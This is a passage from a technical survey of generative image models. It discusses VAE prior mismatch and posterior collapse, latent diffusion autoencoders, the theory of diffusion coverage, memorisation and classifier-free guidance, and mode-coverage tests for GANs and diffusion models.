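This is good evidence that holes matter, because the decoder did not change. But an FID of 76 is still very poor, and Dutta and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness on CIFAR-10 to the decoder. Their prior also didn't close the holes completely. A measure of the mismatch between the codes and the prior fell from 0.353 to 0.245, so a better prior might improve the samples further. In another experiment they raised the weight of the KL term until the holes nearly vanished, but FID was poor with every prior they tried because the heavy penalty had ruined the reconstructions.

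Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller mismatch in *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs*. They treat the KL term as a bitrate, the number of bits needed to transmit an image's code. Their autoencoder used 0.25 bits per pixel. The mismatch accounted for 0.00033 bits per pixel, or about 0.1% of the total, and they conclude that it is negligible.

The two results are compatible because the settings differ. Dutta and colleagues used small VAEs and decoded codes drawn straight from the prior, so any hole could spoil a sample. Xu, Zheng and colleagues built a high-bitrate image compressor, trained it with extra losses that reward sharpness, and measured wasted bits. To generate images, they trained another model to produce the codes.

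A mismatch that is negligible for compression can still be serious for generation. At 128 × 128 pixels, the size used in their generation experiments, 0.00033 bits per pixel adds up to about 5.4 bits per image, out of roughly 4,100. If the codes of real images evenly filled one region of the prior, a mismatch of 5.4 bits would mean that only about one in 40 codes drawn from the prior landed there. The true mismatch may well be larger, since they estimated the density of the codes with a diffusion model, and an imperfect model makes the mismatch look smaller. The prior therefore seems to be a secondary cause of blur in small VAEs and a reason not to sample directly from large ones.

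### Posterior collapse

The KL term can also remove all the information from the codes. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives every image the same distribution, the prior, so the KL term is zero and the decoder ignores the code. VAEs with powerful decoders are especially prone to collapse. Lai and colleagues show that if a decoder can model the data without the code, ignoring the code maximises the ELBO. In that case, deeper networks or longer training will not fix the collapse.

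Collapse can also happen with a simple decoder if its noise variance is too large. In the two-point example, ignoring the code is the best solution whenever σ² is at least 9, the variance of the data. A squared error then adds so few nats to the loss that reducing it never makes up for the KL penalty.

The effect of collapse on diversity depends on the decoder. A collapsed VAE with a simple Gaussian decoder returns the same average image for every code. PixelVAE, which Shirvani describes as a way to sharpen VAE output, has a decoder that generates pixels one at a time, each depending on the previous ones. Because this process is itself random, the decoder could produce varied, sharp images even if it ignored the code, but users could no longer control the image by changing the code. PixelVAE is designed so that the code determines the overall content and the decoder adds local detail. PixelVAE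 addresses the likelihood problem directly but increases the risk of collapse.

A weight below 1 on the KL term reduces the penalty for informative codes. Shirvani also describes a schedule by Burgess and colleagues that penalises the difference between the KL divergence and a target that rises from zero during training. This penalises codes that carry too little information as well as those that carry too much.

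### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Learning the decoder's variance is the simplest remedy for blurred reconstructions. Multiplying the loss by 2σ² turns it into the squared error plus 2σ² times the KL term, so σ² determines how much information is worth encoding. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ² fixed at 1, turning a black pixel white adds only 0.5 nats to the loss. If the typical squared error per pixel is 0.01, a learned variance settles near that value, and the same mistake adds 50 nats. The encoder's distributions become narrower and the reconstructions sharper, but the narrower distributions leave larger holes, as in the last row of the first table.

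In 2019, Dai and Wipf addressed this problem by training a second VAE on the codes of the first. To generate an image, the second VAE produces a code and the first decodes it. How much this helps depends on how well the second model fits the codes. In Dutta and colleagues' comparison, the two-stage VAE had an FID of 109.77 on CIFAR-10, no better than the plain VAE's 108.6. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the codes of a different, deterministic autoencoder reached 74.16. These scores came from another team's tests, so small differences mean little.

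Deep hierarchies change both the encoder and the prior. Models such as NVAE replace the single code with many groups of codes, and each group's prior depends on the groups above it. The top groups can set the overall layout while the lower ones add detail. A chain of Gaussians can represent far more complicated distributions than a single Gaussian, and most of the prior is learned. NVAE's FID in the same paper is 47.10 on CIFAR-10 and 15.69 on 64-pixel faces, less than half the plain VAE's scores, although NVAE is also a much larger network. Replacing only its top-level prior lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 42.30. The benchmarks below include coverage scores for VDVAE, another deep hierarchy.

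Hierarchical VAEs are difficult to train, according to Lai and colleagues. The lower levels can often reconstruct the image on their own, so the upper levels receive little useful signal, a partial form of posterior collapse. Diffusion models keep the layered structure but replace the learned encoder with a fixed procedure for adding noise, so training cannot cause the encoder to stop passing on information.

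Discrete codes avoid the trade-off between overlap and holes in another way. In a VQ-VAE, the encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each image gets a single grid of entries, with no Gaussian spread to make neighbouring codes overlap. Engineers then freeze the trained autoencoder and train a separate model, the learned prior, to generate grids like those of real images. VQ-VAE-2 extended this to grids at several scales (a later section covers how well its images train classifiers). Images that share a grid still get the same output, so a squared-error decoder can blur details the grid doesn't record. The codebook can also collapse, leaving most entries unused. In one test by Xu, Zheng and colleagues, a standard model of this type used only 16.4% of its codebook.

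### VAEs inside latent diffusion models

Few leading image generators now sample from a VAE's Gaussian prior, but many contain a VAE. In a latent diffusion model, engineers first train a VAE to compress images, then train a diffusion model on the compressed codes (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The diffusion model generates a new code, and the VAE's decoder turns it into pixels. The diffusion model is in effect a very strong second-stage prior, so holes in the Gaussian prior matter much less.

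Decoders are also trained with a different loss now. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) lists the terms that have become standard: pixel error, a perceptual error based on image features, a penalty on the codes, and an adversarial loss like a GAN's. The perceptual and adversarial terms reward plausible texture instead of the average that squared error alone favors. A sharp output may still differ from the original in fine detail, because the decoder has to generate whatever the code left out.

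In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from compression. They took 100,000 real photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled image dataset, and passed them through the autoencoders of three well-known image generators, without using any diffusion model. They trained a classifier on each set of reconstructions and tested it on real images that had not been compressed. They repeated the test using only the high frequencies, which carry fine texture and edges, or only the low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading.

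| Frequencies used | Original photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | SDXL autoencoder | Flux autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| High only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Low only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

Accuracy on full images fell by two or three points, but accuracy on high frequencies fell by about 14. Some of the drop may come from classifiers learning textures that the decoder added and real photographs lack, rather than from lost information. Either way, the autoencoder changes fine detail in ways that affect classification, and a better diffusion model trained on the same codes cannot undo this.

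Several groups are trying to replace these VAEs with representation autoencoders. They freeze a vision network that was already trained to recognise image content, use its internal features as the code, and train a decoder to turn those features back into pixels. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), for example, uses DINOv3 as the vision network. No KL term pulls the codes towards a Gaussian, so the diffusion model has to learn whatever distribution the features have.

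This approach is again weak on fine detail. Vision networks learn features for recognising objects, and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports that images reconstructed from these features are often visibly degraded. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combine features from several layers instead of using only the last, since earlier layers keep more spatial detail. They also address a problem with the original method, which worked poorly with a standard form of guidance and so required engineers to train a second, weaker diffusion model.

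Latent diffusion still largely relies on VAEs trained for reconstruction, according to *RAE-AR* (April 2026), and researchers are still improving them. *GuaVAE* (November 2026), for example, trains the VAE together with the diffusion model. Joint training can make the variance of the codes collapse. *RoAR-VAE* recounts that this happened in an earlier method, REPA-E, when the diffusion loss could adjust the encoder. Codes that hardly vary are easy for a diffusion model to predict, but they carry little information about the image. REPA-E therefore blocks the diffusion loss from adjusting the encoder and trains the encoder with the usual VAE loss and a separate loss that aligns the diffusion model's features with those of a pretrained vision network.

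## Theory of diffusion models: broad coverage from training, concentration from guidance

Diffusion models, like basic VAEs, learn by minimising a squared error, so the network's best prediction is again an average. Their images are still sharp because the model generates each one in many steps, predicting a new average at each step. Training also favours broad coverage of the data. Much of the lack of variety that users see comes from the guidance they apply when they generate images.

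### Adding noise and taking it away

Let x₀ be a training image and ε an array of pure Gaussian noise of the same size. The noising process mixes the two:

x_t = α·x₀ + σ·ε, with α² + σ² = 1

At time t = 0, α is 1 and the image is clean. At t = 1, α is 0 and only noise remains. The noise schedule determines how quickly α falls in between. The network receives x_t and t, and predicts the noise that went in. Training minimises the denoising loss:

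average of ‖predicted ε − true ε‖², over training images, noise levels and random draws of noise

A prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the clean image, since subtracting σ times the noise from x_t and dividing by α gives x₀. It also gives a prediction of the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised images and points towards where they are more common. The score equals −1/σ times the average noise given x_t, so theorists often call the training "score matching". Other versions, such as the flow matching used in the FLUX image models, predict a velocity instead, but Lai and colleagues treat them all as equivalent descriptions of one process.

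At each sampling step, the network predicts the clean image and the noise, and the sampler recombines the two predictions with slightly less noise than before. This deterministic sampler is called DDIM. Other samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step.

### Why averaging does not leave a blur

Take the two-point data from the VAE section, half at −3 and half at 3. The best prediction of the clean value is

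average of x₀ given x_t = 3·tanh(3α·x_t / σ²)

It has the same S shape as the VAE's decoder, but the curve gets steeper as the noise falls. Suppose the sampler starts at x = 0.5 and takes four equal steps in α:

| α before the step | Current value | Predicted clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.70 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

The first prediction is 0, the same blend of the two modes that a VAE might return, and a sampler that jumped straight to it would output a blur. DDIM instead uses the prediction to move only a short distance, then predicts again from a point where the answer is less ambiguous, and its last step ends at 3. With sufficiently small steps, every positive start ends at 3 and every negative start at −3, so each mode correctly gets half of the samples. With only four steps, a start very close to zero still ends between the modes.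 We return to this failure in the tests on known modes below.

Small steps also ease the continuity problem from the GAN section. A deterministic diffusion sampler is also a continuous function, so it needs the same slope of about 90 to cross the gap between the Gaussian modes at −3 and 3. But if the stretching is spread evenly over 50 steps, each step stretches distances by only about 9%.

### What the loss guarantees about coverage

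Training uses every image at many noise levels, so the loss penalizes the network for ignoring any part of the data. In the two-point example, a network that could output only 3 would restore every lightly noised −3 to 3, an error of 6 each time. A GAN generator that never produces spaniels incurs no such direct penalty, because its loss averages over its own samples.

In *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) bound the KL divergence between the ideal path from noise to image and the path the model follows. The bound is the average squared error of the score plus a term for the finite step size. Because the average is taken over real, noised data, it bounds the forward KL, the direction that favours coverage. The usual loss differs slightly from this bound because it uses the error in the predicted noise, which is the score error multiplied by the noise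 level σ, so errors at low noise levels count for less.

Their main theorem bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the data and the model assign to any set of images. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

√KL(p‖Gaussian) · e^(−T) + (L√(d·h) + L·m·h)·√T + δ·√T

The first term is the error from starting with pure noise instead of data noised for time T, and it shrinks as T grows. The middle term comes from taking steps of size h, where d is the number of pixel values and m the typical size of a data point. In the last term, δ is the root-mean-square error of the learned score. The theorem assumes that m is finite, that the true score changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that δ is small at every noise level used. The data may have any number of modes, however far apart. Earlier results either excluded such data or required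 a number of steps that grew exponentially.

A total variation distance of 0.05 would mean that no breed's share of the output is off by more than five percentage points. A breed that makes up 10% of the data would have to appear in at least 5% of samples, but one that makes up 3% could be missing entirely. Coverage is therefore guaranteed for common modes, but for rare ones only if the score is very accurate.

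Photographs do not strictly satisfy the assumptions, because they probably occupy a thin surface in the space of pixel values, where the score has no finite limit as the noise vanishes. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the sampler slightly early. The theorem then applies to any data with bounded values, and the output is close to a very slightly noised version of the data. The number of steps in the theorem is impractically large, growing as L²d divided by the square of the desired accuracy. For 64-pixel colour images, with L = 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, that is over a million steps before constants and logarithms, whereas engineers commonly use 20 to 50.

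A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes an accurate score. Chen and colleagues say that nobody can yet prove that training a neural network will find one. They also point out that known hardness results for learning some mixtures of Gaussians carry over to learning their scores.

### Nearly blind to proportions

An accurate score can still be a poor guide to how common each mode is. Inside a well-separated mode, the score depends on the shape of that mode and hardly at all on how much probability it holds. Doubling a density everywhere in a region leaves the gradient of its logarithm unchanged. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, measured the effect with the Fisher divergence, half the average squared difference between two scores over the data. For equal Gaussian modes at −6 and 6, it behaves like this:

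| Share the model gives to the left mode (correct share 50%) | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0000000012 |
| 10% | 0.000000038 |
| 0.1% | 0.00000076 |
| 0% | 36 |

The first three values come from the paper. The last follows because the score of a model with no left mode is off by 12 over half the data. The loss for matching the score of clean data is therefore very large when a mode is missing, but it barely rises when a mode is 500 times too rare.

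Diffusion models avoid much of this problem because they also learn scores at high noise. Adding noise preserves the modes' proportions and brings the modes closer together. When α has fallen to 0.25, the modes at −6 and 6 have moved to −1.5 and 1.5 and overlap, so the score between them depends strongly on their relative weights. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is enough to recover the weights accurately for mixtures of two Gaussians with equal spread, in any dimension. In one of the paper's examples, with the modes 9 units apart, the squared error in a mode's weight is at most about 2.7 times the squared-error loss averaged over all noise levels.

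The proof compares mixtures that differ only in their weights. A real model must learn the modes and the weights together, and *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that none of this work covers that case. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) adds that averaging over noise levels need not remove the insensitivity to the weights, since the weights can be right at high noise and wrong at lower levels, where the modes have separated. Errors at low noise should matter more for models that must compute probabilities than for sampling, because a sample's mode is usually determined by the time the modes have separated.

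How much the overlapping levels help depends on the noise schedule. Dennehy and colleagues trained a model on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, with 40% ones, and generated samples in 100 steps. With an ordinary schedule, the share of ones was within 1% of its true value. With a schedule designed to pass quickly through the informative noise levels, the share was off by 31% of its true value, or about 12 percentage points, though the digits looked equally good. The same pattern appeared with Gaussian mixtures and a mathematically exact score, so the errors came from the coarse steps and not from training. The researchers chose these schedules to produce errors, but engineers do choose schedules for speed, and inspecting single images would not reveal such errors.

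*When Scores Learn Geometry* offers a reason why samples can look realistic even when the learned score is imperfect. At a low noise level σ, the score's information about where realistic images lie is stronger than its information about how probability is spread among them by a factor of order 1/σ², or roughly 10,000 at σ = 0.01. A moderately accurate score can therefore lead samples to realistic images, but getting the frequencies of those images right takes a much more accurate one.

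### The exact solution is the training set

Training averages the loss over a finite set of images. The function that minimises this average exactly predicts the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to x_t. As the noise falls, the nearest image takes almost all the weight. A model that minimised the loss exactly would therefore output only its training images, and diffusion models generate new ones because they do not reach that minimum.

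Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that whether a model memorises its training images depends on how long it is trained. They trained a standard network on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces, and measured image quality and memorisation at intervals. They counted a sample as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 4 million parameters, quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of images. Memorisation began at about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. By the same arithmetic, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start to memorise before its image quality levelled off.

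More repetition per image cannot explain the pattern, because it persisted when every update used the whole training set. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the function being learned. Near zero noise, the exact solution has a sharp feature around every training image, while the true score is much smoother. Neural networks learn smooth functions first. They confirmed the mechanism in a simplified network they could solve mathematically, which learns different parts of the score at different rates. The time needed to learn the general structure did not depend on the number of training images, while the time needed to learn the image-specific part grew in proportion to that number.

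With enough data for its size, a network cannot represent the sharp solution and never memorises, however long it trains. The experiments used networks of at most 16 million parameters and a simpler optimiser than most engineers use, so the 300-step figure may not apply to large models. The quality and memorisation scores also do not measure whether a model stopped in the safe period has learned rare kinds of face as well as common ones. Bonnaire and colleagues also note that large models, including Stable Diffusion, have reproduced a noticeable portion of their training images.

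### Guidance and the distribution it misses

So far the model has sampled the distribution it learned. Users who type a prompt usually sample something else. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, the sampler runs the network twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = unconditional + γ · (conditional − unconditional)

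The prompt has no effect when the guidance scale γ is 0, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary conditional model without guidance. Values above 1 strengthen the prompt's influence beyond that of the conditional model. Some papers write w for γ − 1.

The usual justification is that guidance samples the tilted distribution, whose density is proportional to

p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ), or equivalently p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

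Here c is the prompt or class. Guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution, which would simply favour images that clearly belong to c. The guided combination equals the tilted distribution's score on clean images, but sampling requires scores at every noise level. The correct scores come from tilting the distribution first and then adding noise. Guidance instead combines the scores of the two distributions after noise has been added to each, which gives different scores at every noise level above zero.

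*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which guided samples do not follow the tilted distribution. Two classes occupy regions that do not overlap, so every point in a class's region belongs to that class with probability 1. Raising 1 to a power leaves it unchanged, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive γ. Guided samples nevertheless concentrate towards the side of the region furthest from the other class.

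### A closed-form model of guidance

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive exactly what guidance samples for one family of distributions. They model the images for a given prompt as a mixture of Gaussians at equal distances from a centre, and the unconditional images as a single Gaussian at that centre. Although the unconditional model has more kinds of image to cover, they argue that making it the simpler one reflects practice, where images generated without a prompt are much worse than those generated with one.

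Under these assumptions, guidance has two effects. First, it multiplies each mode's distance from the centre and its variance by γ, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the mode. Second, it favours samples near the output produced from a starting noise of exactly zero. The guided sampler would produce the magnified mixture without this weighting if its starting noise had γ times the normal variance. Real samplers start from ordinary noise, so outputs that need extreme starting noise are rarer than in the magnified mixture.

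For the mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), with N(0, 1) as the unconditional model and γ = 3, the magnified modes are N(−9, 3) and N(9, 3). The weighting is

W(x) = √γ · exp(−½(γ − 1) · [Φ⁻¹(F(x))]²)

F is the cumulative distribution of the magnified mixture and Φ is that of a standard Gaussian. A quarter of the magnified mixture lies above x = 9, the mean of the right-hand mode, so F is 0.75 there and W is 1.10. W rises to 1.66 one standard deviation inward, at about 7.3, and falls to 0.24 one standard deviation outward, at about 10.7. As a result, the outer tail mostly disappears and the mode shifts towards the centre.

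| Distribution | Middle half of the right-hand mode |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| Tilted distribution, γ = 3 | 8.3 to 9.7 |
| Actual guided samples, γ = 3 | 7.2 to 9.0 |

The guided mode is slightly wider than the unguided one in absolute terms, but narrow relative to its distance from the centre. It also lies far outside the real data, which is consistent with the garish colours of strongly guided images. The guided samples do not follow the tilted distribution.

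Neither mode wins here, because the modes are equally common and the zero-noise point falls exactly between them, where there are almost no samples. The theorem also allows unequal proportions. In one dimension, a smaller mode that holds a share s of the unguided samples keeps Φ(√γ · Φ⁻¹(s)) of the guided ones:

| Share without guidance | Share at γ = 3 | Share at γ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 19% |
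| 25% | 12% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.3% | less than 0.001% |

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the collapse as bounded and prove that the weighting never becomes narrower than a Gaussian with the modes' original spread. This bound keeps the samples from shrinking to a single image, but it does not protect a small mode. The magnification moves such a mode ever further from the favoured point, and in this example its share falls towards zero as γ grows.

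### Tests on image models

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B, and diffusion transformers (DiT) that they trained on ImageNet classes. They generated 10,000 images per prompt or class at each guidance scale γ and clustered the compressed images. As γ rose, clusters moved outward along the line from the unconditional average to their own average at γ = 12, and showed no net movement along random directions. This is weak support, because a line chosen to pass through a cluster's final position is bound to show movement. The shape of the clusters is better evidence. After they rescaled each cluster to the same mean and spread, strong guidance still left a longer tail on the inner side and a shorter one on the outer side, as the weighting predicts.

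In their most direct test, they predicted which mode would dominate. They chose prompts for FLUX-Klein-9B whose images split between two options, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They generated images from the same 512 starting noises at guidance scales from 1 to 12, and used a vision-language model to label each image. The prediction required the image generated from all-zero noise, but that input is so unlike the model's training inputs that it often produces artefacts. They therefore removed only the coarse patterns from ordinary noise and generated eight images that way. They made a prediction for a prompt only if all eight images showed the same option.

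The predicted option gained share as guidance increased, and the other option survived even at γ = 12. The five featured prompts had the largest gains among those where the winner started below 60%, so they show that the effect exists but not its typical size. The losing option's survival is also expected for such evenly split prompts, because under the one-dimensional formula an option that starts at 45% still has 33% at γ = 12. The test therefore provides little evidence about kinds of image that start out rare, where the theory predicts much heavier losses.

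### Outer edge or inward lean?

Chidambaram and colleagues had reached a rather different conclusion two years earlier. They assumed that the unconditional distribution is an equal mixture of two classes and that the prompt selects one of them. They proved that if the classes are confined to separate intervals, the probability that a guided sample ends up near the outer end of the chosen interval approaches 1 as the guidance strength γ grows. Guidance subtracts the pull of the unconditional model, which is partly toward the other class, and so pushes samples away from that class. During sampling, the path overshoots the interval and then returns to it.

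Both analyses predict exaggerated features and less diversity, but they differ on where in a mode the samples gather. Chidambaram and colleagues predict that samples gather against the outer edge, while Pfrommer and colleagues predict that they lean inward from the magnified mean. Both results are exact under their own assumptions, so the difference comes from how well the unconditional model represents the other classes. If it represents them well, guidance mainly avoids them, but if it captures only a rough average, guidance mainly exaggerates departures from that average. Real image clusters show the inward lean, which favours the second description for current models. However, Pfrommer and colleagues concede that their model unrealistically gives conditional and unconditional images the same spread, and they add that better unconditional models could make their model obsolete.

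The overshoot may also explain why very strong guidance ruins images. It takes samples through regions that noised data rarely reach, where the network has had little training. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any nonzero average error in the estimated score, there are cases in which sufficiently strong guidance sends nearly all samples outside the support of the data distribution.

Neither analysis explains why moderate guidance improves fidelity. Their main results assume exact scores, in which case unguided samples already follow the data distribution and guidance has no fidelity errors to correct. The improvement must come from how guidance interacts with the errors of a trained network, and the evidence for this is experimental.

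## Tests on data whose modes are known

To measure how often real training loses or blends modes, researchers build a dataset with a known number of modes, train a model on it, and count the modes that appear in a few thousand generated samples.

### How the counting works

Three datasets became standard. The ring consists of eight narrow two-dimensional Gaussians spaced evenly around a circle, and the grid has 25 of them in five rows of five. Neighbouring centres in the grid are 40 standard deviations apart. The third dataset is Stacked MNIST, the three-digit images from the R3GAN tests. Each colour channel holds one digit, and a classifier trained on ordinary digits identifies the digit in each channel to determine which of the 1,000 combinations an image shows.

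*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scores. On the ring and grid, a mode counts as found if at least one sample lands within three standard deviations of its centre. The share of samples that land this close to any centre measures fidelity, and a perfect model would score 98.9%. A third score, the reverse KL between the modes' proportions in the generated and real data, is needed because a mode counts as found even if the model rarely produces it. In a test with 26,000 samples from Stacked MNIST, a perfect model makes each combination of digits about 26 times. A model that made one combination ten times too rarely would still produce it at least once in 93% of tests.

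Early GANs did badly even on the lenient count. Lin and colleagues trained a plain GAN ten times on each Gaussian dataset. On average it found 6.3 of the 8 modes in the ring and 17.3 of the 25 in the grid, although about 95% or more of its samples were close to a centre. On Stacked MNIST, their DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, found 79 of the 1,000 combinations. Its reverse KL was 4.50 nats, the same as for a model that produced only 11 combinations, each equally often.

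### Three remedies for GANs

Minibatch discrimination, from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), adds a layer to the discriminator that sums each image's similarity to every other image in the batch and passes the total on with the image's own features. The training code calculates these totals separately for real and generated batches, so the discriminator can use unusually high totals to detect a generator that keeps producing similar images.

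*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) changes the generator's update instead. It simulates the discriminator's next K updates, scores the generator against the resulting discriminator, and computes how those updates would change if the generator changed. If moving all the generator's samples to one point would lead the discriminator to reject that point, the generator's gradient accounts for this. Training the discriminator for K extra steps leaves out the generator's effect on those steps, which may be why extra steps alone rarely help. The computation needed for each generator update grows in proportion to K.

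Packing is simpler. Lin and colleagues join m images into one input, and the discriminator judges whether the whole pack is real or generated. Only the discriminator's first layer has to grow. Packing penalises missing modes in particular. For example, one model might omit a quarter of the data, while another generates half the data three times as often as the other half. The best possible discriminator that sees single images is right 62.5% of the time against either model. With pairs, its accuracy rises to 72% against the model with missing data but only to 66% against the other.

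The table gives the average number of modes each method recovered. The last two columns come from smaller GANs, whose discriminators were a quarter or half the size of the generator.

| Method | Ring (8) | Grid (25) | Stacked MNIST, DCGAN (1,000) | Quarter-size discriminator (1,000) | Half-size discriminator (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 25 | 264 | 837 |
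| Unrolling | – | – | 49 | 327 | 817 |
| Packing, 2 images | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, 4 images | 7.8 | 24.8 | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

Lin and colleagues ran every method except unrolling. They copied the unrolling scores from *VEEGAN* (2017), a paper on another remedy, and from Metz and colleagues, who used ten unrolling steps for the last two columns. Packing does best overall. Its advantage does not seem to come from a larger discriminator, since changing the discriminator's size on the grid made little difference to any method. Minibatch discrimination is erratic. It did worse than a plain GAN on the ring, where only 37% of its samples were close to a centre, and on Stacked MNIST with the DCGAN, where its extra layer increased the discriminator from 4 million parameters to 48 million.

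However, the ranking depends heavily on the setup. With the half-size discriminator, the remedies are nearly tied. Metz and colleagues used such small networks because their reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 modes without any remedy. *Multi-Agent Diverse Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that WGAN and unrolled GANs also found all 1,000 when the three digits appeared side by side in a larger image instead of in separate colour channels. A count of 79 therefore applies to one network on one dataset, not to GANs in general.

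Stacked MNIST no longer separates the best models. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, five models besides R3GAN found every mode, but they still produced the modes in different proportions. Adv. DSM, which combines score matching with an adversarial loss, had a reverse KL of 1.49 nats. A model that produced only 225 of the combinations, each equally often, would also have a reverse KL of 1.49. WGAN-GP had a lower reverse KL, 0.73, despite missing some modes.

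### Rare modes and harder data

These datasets all have equally common modes, unlike most real data. *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) shrinks four modes of the ring and ten of the grid to 5% of their normal size. It also applies a stricter rule, counting a mode only if at least 50 samples land near it. Packing had near-perfect scores on equal modes, but here, with two images, it found only 5.4 modes on the ring, compared with 5.0 for a plain GAN. On the grid, packing found 10.3 and the plain GAN 8.3, so both missed some of the 15 common modes as well.

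In *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, Mangalam and Garg (2021) made the data harder by drawing points from a two-dimensional mixture with random weights and passing them through increasingly complicated reversible functions, with outputs of up to 784 dimensions. Because the functions are reversible, they could map each generated sample back to the plane and see which modes were missing. They counted a model as failing if it dropped more than a quarter of the modes despite their best efforts at tuning. A plain GAN with the Adam optimiser passed only the two easiest of the five levels. Unrolled GANs passed four, and no method they tested passed the fifth. MNIST ranked between the first and second levels in difficulty, so success on handwritten digits is weak evidence of success on harder data.

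### The birthday test

Researchers can estimate how many different faces a generator makes, even though nobody can list the modes of a set of face photographs. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, adapted the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. They generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any were near-duplicates. They repeated this to find the batch size at which half the batches contained near-duplicates.

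If a generator makes N images equally often, the chance of a duplicate in a batch of s is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which reaches one half when N is about 0.72·s². A DCGAN trained on celebrity faces reached that point with batches of about 400, which gives N ≈ 115,000. Arora and Zhang instead square the batch size and report 160,000. With N ≈ 115,000, the formula predicts duplicates in 83% of batches of 640, and Arora and Zhang found them in 90%. The training set has about 200,000 photographs, so the GAN produced fewer distinct faces than it was trained on. The training photographs nearest to the duplicates looked different from them, so the GAN had not memorised its training set.

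ALI, a GAN with an added encoder, needed batches of 1,000 before duplicates became likely. Squaring that number gives an estimate of about a million distinct faces. On CIFAR-10, a GAN that generated each class separately needed batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. The formula gives an estimate of about 1,800 distinct cars, compared with 6,000 in the dataset.

The test measures an effective number of distinct images, since a few overproduced images can cause duplicates even when the rest of the output is varied. If one image made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would probably contain it at least twice. Arora and Zhang argue that such overproduction would also be a failure. The result also depends on how well the program finds similar pairs, and a better program could only lower the estimate.

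Arora and Zhang could give no estimate for VAEs because blurring around the hair, eyes and mouth kept them from telling whether two images showed the same face. The test works only on models with good fidelity, which seriously limits its use for comparing the families.

Arora and Zhang also found that diversity grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory of small discriminators predicts. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with batches of 1,024 faces and four discriminator sizes. From the smallest to the largest, duplicates appeared in 100%, 42%, 86% and 65% of the plain DCGAN's batches. With packing, the figures were 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%. Packing made duplicates less common at every size, but a larger discriminator did not reliably increase diversity.

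### Diffusion samples that fall between modes

Diffusion models rarely lose whole modes on these datasets. Their typical error is to produce samples in the empty space between modes. One cause is taking too few sampling steps. In the example with data at −3 and 3, four steps with an exact score leave about 3% of samples between −2 and 2. With 50 steps, the share is below one in a million.

Real models make the same error even with many steps. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples, using 1,000 steps for each. Some samples fell between the Gaussians, where there was no training data. More training data, more sampling steps, and moving the third Gaussian further away each made these samples rarer. On the 25-Gaussian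 grid, the stray samples lay between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals.

Aithal and colleagues then replaced the network with the exact score, and the stray samples disappeared, which shows that the network's errors had caused them. This swap is possible only with artificial data, where the exact score has a formula. The errors arise because the ideal prediction of the clean value jumps between modes, and the jump is hard to learn. In the example with data at −3 and 3 and a noise level of σ = 0.1, the jump is so abrupt that the slope at the midpoint is about 900. The network learned a smoother curve, so samples near the midpoint got a prediction between the modes and stayed there.

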